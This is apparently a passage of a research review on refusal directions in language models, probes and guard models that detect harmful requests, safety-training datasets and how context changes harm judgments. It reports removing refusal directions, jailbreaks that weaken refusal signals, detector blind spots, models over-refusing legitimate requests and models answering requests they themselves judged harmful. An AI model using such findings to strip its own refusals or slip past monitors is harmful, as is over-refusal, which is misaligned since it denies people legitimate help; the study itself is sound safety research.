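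| Equal numbers from all 11 sets, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| All 11 sets, with filtering, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Result that the main text gives for the mixture | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The main text describes the last row as the result for equal numbers of prompts from all 11 sets, but the appendix reports much worse results for that sampling method. Qwen's 87.1% matches the figure for the curated sample, which comes entirely from WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five samples under another method, which also filtered prompts by their wording and by how clearly the model refused them. The row therefore seems to combine best-of-five results for Llama and Gemma with a single-source result for Qwen.

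These results undermine the claim that directions transfer because their sources are mixed. The direction from the curated WildGuardMix sample beat the plain mixture on all three models. XSTest's direction also beat it on Qwen and, narrowly, on Llama, although the main text gives lower figures for XSTest on those models (73.5% and 32.9%). The other WildGuardMix direction had almost no effect on Gemma, so the choice of prompts within a dataset can matter as much as the choice of dataset. The plain mixture's results also depended heavily on the sample, ranging from 17% to 64% on Qwen.

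A related problem with the claim about removing a single safety direction is that the paper doesn't identify the prompts used to find that direction. The claim rests on a separate test in which Gemma stopped refusing all of SORRY-Bench's requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. The WildGuardMix direction in the table is very unlikely to be responsible, because it changed under 2% of Gemma's refusals.

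Some of the findings hold up better. On Gemma, none of the 11 original directions changed more than 15% of refusals. Even the best direction for Gemma left in place about 60% of its refusals of CoCoNot's non-safety requests, though it ended nearly all its other refusals. So a direction that accounts for refusals of harmful requests can miss much of what makes a model decline other requests. The test counts any answer that isn't a refusal, so these percentages aren't attack success rates.

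### Several directions from one pair of datasets

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found many working directions with a single pair of datasets. Their harmful requests came from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and their harmless ones again came from Alpaca. So if two datasets produce different directions, the model may still refuse their requests in the same way.

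Their method searches for a refusal direction instead of calculating one by subtracting averages. It starts with a random direction and adjusts it step by step towards three goals: adding it should cause refusals of harmless requests, removing it should stop refusals of harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. On average, the resulting directions did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores than directions found by difference in means. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from how they found the direction, not from the loss of refusal itself.

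The team then extended the search to whole groups of directions. Given $N$ directions $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ at right angles to one another, they looked for cases in which every combination

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

with at least one weight above zero, also controls refusal. Such a group forms a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a flat plane that lies between them. The two edges of that quarter have a cosine similarity of 0, yet adding either one makes the model refuse. Low similarity between the directions from two datasets is therefore compatible with their having the same effect, as Joad and colleagues found when they added theirs.

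Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers transform and combine activations. Removing one direction early on can change how strongly another appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected. They still found several independent directions that control refusal, which is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than low similarity alone. However, their search depended partly on earlier work, since it learned from sample answers and refusals that the team produced with a difference-in-means direction.

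### Judging harm and declining to help

A model could refuse because it represents a request as harmful, or because the wording triggers a stock refusal. The usual method can't distinguish these causes, since it compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates them by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

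At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request that it was about to answer resembled the harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, they found that the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

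The team designed a reply-inversion test to distinguish them. In each prompt, they state what a user wants to do, ask whether this could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Harmful requests should then get a word of agreement and harmless ones a word common in refusals, the reverse of the usual pattern.

| What the user wants to make | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
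|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| A cake | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| A bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| A bomb | Add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction changed the answer as expected if it altered the model's judgment of harm. Adding the refusal direction led to "No" for both requests, but should have led to "Certainly" if that direction represented harmfulness.

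Zhao and colleagues also conclude that adding the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but the test supports this less well. A reader of their forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The team replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out words associated with refusal. If so, it would produce "No" however the model judged the request, and the answer would no longer show what that judgment was.

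Joad and colleagues found further evidence that the usual recipe mixes harm and refusal. They compared harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered, so that only refusal differed. The resulting direction had a similarity of about 0.10 to the usual one. Comparing refused and answered harmful requests gave a similarity of 0.47. If the usual recipe isolated refusal, both figures should be close to 1. The 0.10 figure is less reliable, because the harmless requests that a model refuses are an unusual group and the direction based on them varied more between samples.

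### Does the harmfulness direction depend on the kind of harm?

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The lowest similarities in Joad and colleagues' results involve requests that aren't harmful, so they don't necessarily conflict with this finding. Joad and colleagues also took their activations from near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal but not harmfulness, and left the earlier position to future work.

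*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also reports that the directions for different harms don't converge on a single direction, although they occupy a shared, structured space. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) finds that many narrower kinds of harm make up this space, but that one direction dominates it. Steering a model along that direction nearly eliminated harmful answers and made the model only slightly less useful.

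The choice of dataset may therefore matter more for a harmfulness direction than for a refusal direction. A harmfulness direction found with AdvBench could work well on other lists of crimes but poorly on subtler harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation is closer to those of known harmful requests or known harmless ones. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. Latent Guard worked because some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the team trained models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) tries to use the signal inside the model itself, through training that ties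 the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

These results suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. But Latent Guard still needs a collection of known requests to compare new ones with. The harmfulness direction varies by category, so Latent Guard's accuracy on persuasion jailbreaks doesn't show how well it would detect a kind of harm missing from that collection.

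### Does the direction track grammar?

*The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a small study by Arthur Vigier posted on a forum, proposes that the refusal direction mostly reflects grammatical form. Vigier wrote 20 groups of four short texts. Each group had a harmful and a harmless command, such as asking for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and a harmful and a harmless statement on the same subjects. Vigier measured how far each text's activation lay along a refusal direction in nine models, from the tiny DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B.

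To compare the effects of form and content, Vigier used partial eta squared,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the variation that a factor explains and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that no factor explains. On average, the figure was 0.638 for form (command or statement) and 0.083 for content (harmful or harmless). The small effect of content also tended to run in an unexpected direction. Vigier's scale put typical commands at the high end, and in 77% of comparisons the harmless text scored higher than the harmful one.

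Vigier, however, derived the direction from 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests as Arditi and colleagues did. Vigier also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text, whereas Arditi and colleagues used a single token after the request. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction because it controlled refusal, but Vigier reports no test of whether adding or removing the phrase-based direction changes a model's behavior. Some of the nine models had no safety training and hardly ever refuse. The study therefore shows that one measure of refusal language responds to grammar, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

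Vigier anticipated part of this objection and calculated a second direction from pairs of harmful and harmless commands. Form still dominated, at 0.613 compared with 0.006 for content. This is surprising for a direction built from differences in content, but the method may explain it. Vigier used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Its standard form first subtracts the average. Subtracting the average from the differences between harmful and harmless commands would discard what those differences have in common, which is what difference in means keeps.

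Grammar could still affect a direction found by Arditi's method if one set of requests had more commands than the other. AdvBench consists of commands and Alpaca is mostly instructions, so the two are fairly well matched in grammar. A harmless set taken from ordinary conversation, with many questions and statements, would match AdvBench less closely. Testing a direction calculated from AdvBench and Alpaca on Vigier's 80 texts would show whether the criticism applies to the studies that use those datasets.

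## Do detectors and safety training built on one dataset work on others?

A harmfulness direction can serve as a detector, as it does in Latent Guard. More often, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to flag harmful requests before the model answers them. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Probes, guard models and chat models trained to refuse all learn what counts as harmful from particular datasets, but they then have to handle requests from other sources.

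### Probes on unseen datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on seven chat models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took the last-layer activation at the last token of each request and used these activations to train a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval, the test set that accompanies BeaverTails.

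The table shows the range across the seven models, in percent. Dolly is a set of ordinary, harmless requests.

| Harmful training data | Correct on new requests from the training datasets | Dolly requests passed as harmless | HarmBench requests flagged | AdvBench requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

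Even the best probe missed more than half of AdvBench, and one missed every request in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn to detect surface patterns instead of harm.

Their other experiments support this to different degrees. Classifiers that only count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, mostly with over 95% accuracy. A probe can therefore score well on these datasets by using cue words and similar patterns, without learning anything deeper, although this doesn't prove that the probes rely on words.

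To test the role of sentence form, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence form of the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

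The way the requests were reworded weakens this result. The team told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example in the instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A model could easily mistake that for a misspelled request about a crime. The team also reworded only harmless requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes could still catch harmful ones in the new form. A probe that labeled everything in GPT-4o's wording harmless would have produced the same recovery.

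The models did much better than the probes when the team asked them directly whether a request was harmful. Three of them correctly classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. Although these requests are blunt and easy to classify, the models could recognize harm that the probes missed.

### Is the threshold to blame?

A probe gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share it flags. That share could be zero even for a probe that scores every harmful request above every harmless one, because all the scores could fall below the threshold.

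Suppose that harmful requests score about 3 on the training datasets and harmless ones about −3, with a threshold of 0. On new datasets, harmful requests score −1 and harmless ones −5. The probe flags nothing, although a threshold of −3 would separate the new requests perfectly. To check for this, researchers use a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big),$$

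where $s$ is the probe's score, $x^+$ is a random harmful request and $x^-$ a random harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In the example, it is 1 on both the old and the new datasets.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy for the unseen datasets, which doesn't directly show whether the threshold was too high or the ranking was poor. However, 9 of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly requests than of the harmful HarmBench requests, and one flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. A high threshold alone would not cause this, so the probes must also have become worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. A lower threshold might still have caught a good part of HarmBench.

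David and Fomin (2026) tested this more directly in *Prompted to Discriminate*. Both work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Using 13 datasets and three models, they trained each probe on all the datasets but one. They then measured how well it ranked the harmful requests from the missing dataset above a common pool of harmless ones.

| Dataset left out of training | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
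|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.98–0.99 | 21–78% |
| HarmBench | 0.81–0.89 | 17–31% |

The probes ranked prompts far better than the accuracy figures in *False Sense of Security* would suggest. The misplaced threshold probably explains part of the earlier collapse in accuracy, and training on a single harmful dataset may explain more of it. But these probes' training data included HarmBench, whose standard requests imitate AdvBench, so AdvBench was not an entirely new test.

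The last column is more relevant to anyone who wants to use a probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms, and the probes still missed more than two-thirds of HarmBench. Guard models can have the same problem. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that one deployed safety classifier has an AUROC of 0.94 but detects only 30% of harmful prompts at a low false-alarm rate.

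David and Fomin improved the ranking by adding an instruction to classify the request and reading the activations after it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. The labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign", which suggests that the instruction to classify helps more than any definition of harm. At the strict setting, however, the share of HarmBench caught rose from 24% to 45% with "malicious" and "benign" but fell to 4.5% with "A" and "B".

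### Grammar and topic

Grammar could also explain part of the collapse. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions and AdvBench is all commands. A probe trained on the first two could therefore learn to flag questions as harmful and classify AdvBench's commands as harmless. Vigier found a similar effect of grammar on a measure of refusal language. But Dolly contains many ordinary questions, and the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged only 5% to 11% of it, much less than they would have if they had relied on grammar alone.

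*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained probes on five models using AdvBench and Alpaca, which are fairly well matched in grammar. On new AdvBench requests and harmless ones from XSTest, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 for every model. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests that cover the same topic in similar wording. In each pair, one request asks for something harmful, such as deploying malware, and the other for legitimate work, such as analyzing malware after an attack.

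AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. With their original thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Choosing a new threshold from other pairs helped, but still left an average error rate of 23% to 33% across the two kinds of request, where guessing would give 50%.

Schwarz's probes flagged harmless requests, and those in *False Sense of Security* missed harmful ones. Both failures could happen because the probes learned what their training requests have in common. HarmBench's requests may not resemble those in ForbiddenQuestions, while a legitimate question about malware closely resembles an AdvBench request.

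When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic in all three models tested. The activations therefore contain the distinction, and whether a probe detects it depends on the training data. But language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz chose which to keep, so a probe could also have learned a pattern in how those models write legitimate requests.

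Replacing the harmless control prompts can change a probe's measured performance much more in some languages than in others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English requests and tested them on several languages. When it replaced unrelated harmless prompts with XSTest's, which resemble the harmful ones, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell by only 0.003 in English but by 0.276 in languages with little training text. The probes had seemed to transfer well to those languages only because the original harmless prompts were so easy to distinguish from the harmful ones.

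A probe can rank harmless requests below nearly all harmful ones and still flag them if its threshold is too low. The small drop in English can therefore be consistent with *False Sense of Security*, where probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another.

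### Recognizing the dataset instead of the harm

A detector trained on many datasets can still do worse on a new one, even though no single style stands for harm in its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as an email. When the datasets were mixed and some prompts were held back for testing, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. This fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. On three other models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

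Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could label prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell, by about 12.5 percentage points, on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so one-sided datasets aren't the only cause of the drop. Several standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training data did not eliminate it.

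The probe caught 91% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out, but only 43% of HarmBench. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, but they can't account for all the misses. Even if the probe had missed every one, it would have caught only 57% of the others.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) asked in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* whether activations help a detector beyond what it can learn from the text itself. They trained detectors on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests and tested them on 2,248 reworded ones. Some harmful requests used slang or came with a persuasive argument, and some harmless ones contained alarming words, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

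The table shows medians across 15 models. For the last column, the team set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%.

| Detector | AUROC on reworded requests | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Classifier using a separate embedding model | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 0.81 | 32% |
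| Llama Guard 3, with its own training | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar requests, but this did not predict how well they would do on reworded ones. They beat the word-count baseline, so they weren't relying on vocabulary alone. But a small embedding model did about as well, and the probes caught no more requests than the probed models already refused. Latent Guard ranked the reworded requests less accurately than the word-count baseline on all 15 models.

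The probes' one clear advantage over the embedding classifier was on harmful requests with a persuasive argument, where their AUROC was 0.11 higher. Some detectors that read activations just before the reply caught up to 45% of the harmful requests. But these detectors largely tracked whether the model was about to refuse, so they would be of little use against a jailbreak that had already stopped the model from refusing.

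### Telling kinds of harm apart

Activations contain detailed information about the kind of harm in a request. In a side experiment in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to recognize ten harm categories from Aegis 2.0, using 10,583 prompts for training and 982 for testing. AUROC averaged 0.937 across the categories, from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. When they shuffled the labels, the average fell to 0.497, which is about chance, so the method doesn't produce high scores by itself.

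This result doesn't contradict the failures of probes on new datasets. Every prompt in the experiment was harmful, so the classifier never had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The training and test prompts also came from the same dataset, with the same sources and annotators.

Much of the information may come from vocabulary. AUROC was already 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 layers, before much processing, and prompts about illegal weapons often mention guns. *False Sense of Security* similarly found that first-layer probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of familiar requests but only 23% to 33% of AdvBench requests.

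A harder test is to leave whole categories out of training. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3 passed such a test, but passing required an AUROC of 0.75. A probe with that score ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in a quarter of comparisons.

### Guard models on other people's requests

Guard models usually learn from many more examples than probes do, but their results also depend heavily on the test dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a version of Llama Guard caught 97% of the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with a 3% false-alarm rate, but only 29% of the jailbreaks.

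In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found much weaker results even on plain requests. They built a benchmark, BELLS, with 11 harm categories, ten of which match JailbreakBench's. They tested several guard products and asked general chat models whether each request was "harmful or not". The table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests that each system caught in six of the categories, with about 30 requests in each.

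| System | Malware and hacking | Fraud | Disinformation | Privacy | Expert advice | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lakera Guard | 90 | 83 | 47 | 53 | 43 | 63 |
| NeMo Guard (NVIDIA) | 93 | 90 | 87 | 93 | 27 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 80 | 87 | 47 | 43 | 47 | 70 |
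| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 97 | 70 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general capability matters more than specialized training for detecting misuse. The general models did better in most categories, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless requests, compared with 19% for NeMo Guard, the specialized product that was best at catching plain requests. But NeMo Guard is itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with detailed instructions.

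The comparison is less fair to some of the other products. Prompt Guard is meant to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. Both it and LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks, so their near-zero scores on plain requests partly reflect what they were built to detect. GPT-4 had an advantage because it first labelled the requests by harmfulness. Human reviewers then checked the labels, but requests that GPT-4 classed as harmful were probably still more likely to end up in the harmful set.

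GPT-4 usually caught more harmful requests than Llama Guard 4, and it was far ahead on privacy and weapons, but it caught only 30% of the requests for expert advice, while Llama Guard 4 caught 47%. This is probably because GPT-4 didn't classify requests for legal or medical advice as harmful, rather than because it understood them less well. Harm taxonomies disagree on the same point. When a guard model does badly on a new dataset, it may have failed to recognize a harm or may be applying a different definition.

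Developers can teach a guard model what counts as unsafe by training it on written policies, but the gains may not carry over to other tests. *UniGuard* (2026) supplemented a small guard model's training data with policies from the training set of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether guard models can apply stated rules. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its gains on two others, ATBench and DynaBench, were minor.

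BELLS also compared how chat models classified requests with how they responded to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. An accurate detector could block those requests, but a model will decline them itself only if its safety training teaches it to refuse requests it identifies as harmful.

### What safety training teaches

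Safety training can also look successful on one dataset and not on another. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* found that a model can keep refusing AdvBench prompts after further training while answering other requests that are just as blunt. How broadly a model refuses depends partly on what it learns from the training examples, and that can be quite different from what their labels suggest.

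Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, is one of the most widely used safety training datasets. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, report that more than 200 models have been trained on it. To create the "harmless" part, crowdworkers who were given no definition of harm tried to get harmful answers out of a model. They picked the more harmful of two answers, and the other was treated as the preferred answer.

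Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred answers, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined or explained the problem
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse

The prompts were uneven too. Some concerned violent crimes, while one asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

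Chehbouni and colleagues, following earlier work, first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. At this stage, a model learns from nonsensical and harmful preferred answers as if they were good examples. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. A harmful preferred answer can still be useful in this second stage if the rejected answer is worse.

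The team then used the dataset to train three small models that had little or no earlier safety training. They found that this could make a model over-refuse more for some demographic groups than for others. One possible reason is that words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part's prompts than in the helpful part's, so a model could learn to associate them with requests it should avoid. Like a probe, it would then be reacting to words that happened to accompany harm in the training data. The three models are far smaller and older than today's models, so the effect may not be the same size in those.

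Better training examples don't guarantee broader learning either. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared different kinds of training material on older Claude models. Training on cases similar to a particular test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits of the model's behavior.

Training material that taught reasons had a wider effect. After the team trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is a different task from behaving well. Documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and the reasons for them also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

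This is encouraging evidence that safety training can carry over to situations unlike the training examples. But the work comes from one developer, and it tested how a model behaves when it faces a dilemma itself, not whether it refuses harmful requests from users. A closer test for refusal would train a model on a few kinds of harm, such as fraud and malware, and on harmless requests about the same topics. Researchers would measure how often the model refuses requests involving harms missing from the training data, such as harassment, before and after the training. If the model had learned only to avoid the topics in its training data, those refusals would hardly change.

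## What makes a request harmful besides its topic?

Questions about drugs or weapons can be harmless, so a model that avoids them all has learned to recognize topics rather than harm. Answering an innocent question can also get someone hurt. Most datasets give each request a single label, "harmful", which can mean that the topic is offensive, the asker has bad intent, the possible harm is severe, the harm is likely, an answer would add much to what is freely available, or the request breaches company policy.

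### One question about a medicine

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is too much. The right answer depends on the circumstances.

| What matters | Situation | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The word "overdose" sounds alarming, but nothing else does | Gives the daily limit and says what to do if someone exceeds it |
| Intent | The user has just said they want to die | Gives no amounts, responds to the distress and points to emergency help |
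| Severity | The user asks about vitamin C instead, where too much usually means an upset stomach | Needs fewer warnings |
| Likelihood | The chatbot serves only hospital pharmacists | Can go into clinical detail |
| Added information | The user wants a personal calculation that no leaflet contains | Needs more care than a fact printed on every packet |
| Policy | A shop's chatbot has instructions not to give medical advice | Refers the user to a pharmacist, although answering might do no harm |

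Several of these can go into one estimate of the harm that an answer adds. If different kinds of people ask the same question, then

$$\Delta H = \sum_k p_k\, s_k\,(a_k - b_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of askers of kind $k$, $s_k$ is the severity of the harm that could follow, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are its probabilities if the model answers and if it doesn't. Intent affects the estimate through the mix of askers. If the answer is already on the packet, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are nearly equal, and the added harm is close to zero however severe an overdose would be. For a parent whose child has swallowed tablets, $a_k$ may be lower than $b_k$, so refusing would do harm. Topic and company policy don't appear in the formula at all.

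A request can also lead to harm without an alarming topic or a bad motive. In an example from Chen, Davidson and Lake's *SAGE-Eval* (2025), someone plans to pack melon balls for a ten-month-old's lunch and asks for other ideas. A good answer first warns that melon balls are a choking hazard. The benchmark uses 104 such safety facts from reputable organizations. A list of requests to refuse would leave this question out, since the parent needs an answer that includes a warning.

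### How far context changes a judgment

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge the same request differently in different situations. It paired each of 450 requests from SORRY-Bench (apparently an earlier release, since the current one has 440) with two contexts, one intended to make answering safe and one intended to make it unsafe. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

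About 21 crowdworkers judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgments (p < 0.0001), and Sun and colleagues call the effect substantial. The p-value doesn't show how large the effect was, because with almost 19,000 judgments even a modest shift could produce a p-value that low.

The same items can test models as judges. A model that ignored context would misjudge one item in every pair where the human majority's verdict changed with the context. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists how often seven models matched the majority, from 77.8% for GPT-4o to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of Dolphin, the model without safety training, scored 80.3%, slightly above GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people particularly in the safe contexts, so safety training may have made GPT-4o too quick to judge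 requests harmful.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the effect more clearly, though with a model as the judge. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile a health or finance professional had written. The researchers instructed o3 to consider the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

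Answers that scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user scored between 5 and 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects. But no human experts checked the ratings, and a judge given details of a user's debts and illnesses may rate almost any advice as less safe.

Users could tell the chatbot more about themselves, so the team added one, three or five personal facts to each question. They chose either the facts professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they would be likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap.

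### How context changes a model's answers

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) used CASE-Bench's safe contexts to study what happens when a user has a legitimate purpose. For each of 398 harmful-looking requests, they made a checklist of harmless information that would serve the user's purpose, with 18 items on average. In one example, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure online.

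When 14 models saw only the request, they supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. When the user stated the purpose in the same message, they supplied 25.1% to 72.1%. The models therefore had much of the information but withheld it. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 20.2% to 45.9%, while its harmfulness stayed at 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3.1 also became more helpful, but its harmfulness rose from 2.2 to 2.9.

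Zheng and colleagues also found that 13 of the 14 models gave more of the information when the user explained the purpose over a longer conversation than when the user stated it at the start. This comparison favors longer conversations because they produce several answers, and an item counts if any of them contains it. Explaining still made a difference, since the models gave much less of the information when users only objected or rephrased the request.

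Earlier conversation can change a model's behavior even when it gives no information about the user's purpose. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real cybersecurity requests, sent either directly or after an earlier exchange. On ambiguous requests, the models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after a conversation containing a refusal and 81.0% after one in which the assistant had agreed to help. On another set of requests, a neutral conversation about breaking a task into steps lowered compliance from 74.2% to 57.2%. A refusal rate measured on single messages can therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model responds midway through a conversation, even when the request is no more dangerous there.

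### Who decides what is unsafe?

People can also disagree about an answer when they all see the same context. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to measure this disagreement instead of removing it. For the main part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a Google chatbot. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the more usual three to five.

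Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political views and policy violations, such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall rating of the conversation was "unsafe". A chatbot that endorsed a product could therefore get the same overall rating as one that helped somebody hurt themselves. Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

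Agreement among raters varied by demographic group, but the pattern depended on the measure. By a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By two measures of how evenly votes split, white raters agreed more than other groups and multiracial raters agreed less. Only 13 raters were multiracial, so the result for that group could reflect a few individuals. Aroyo and colleagues also cite an earlier study, which found that African American and LGBTQ raters scored toxicity significantly differently from those in neither group.

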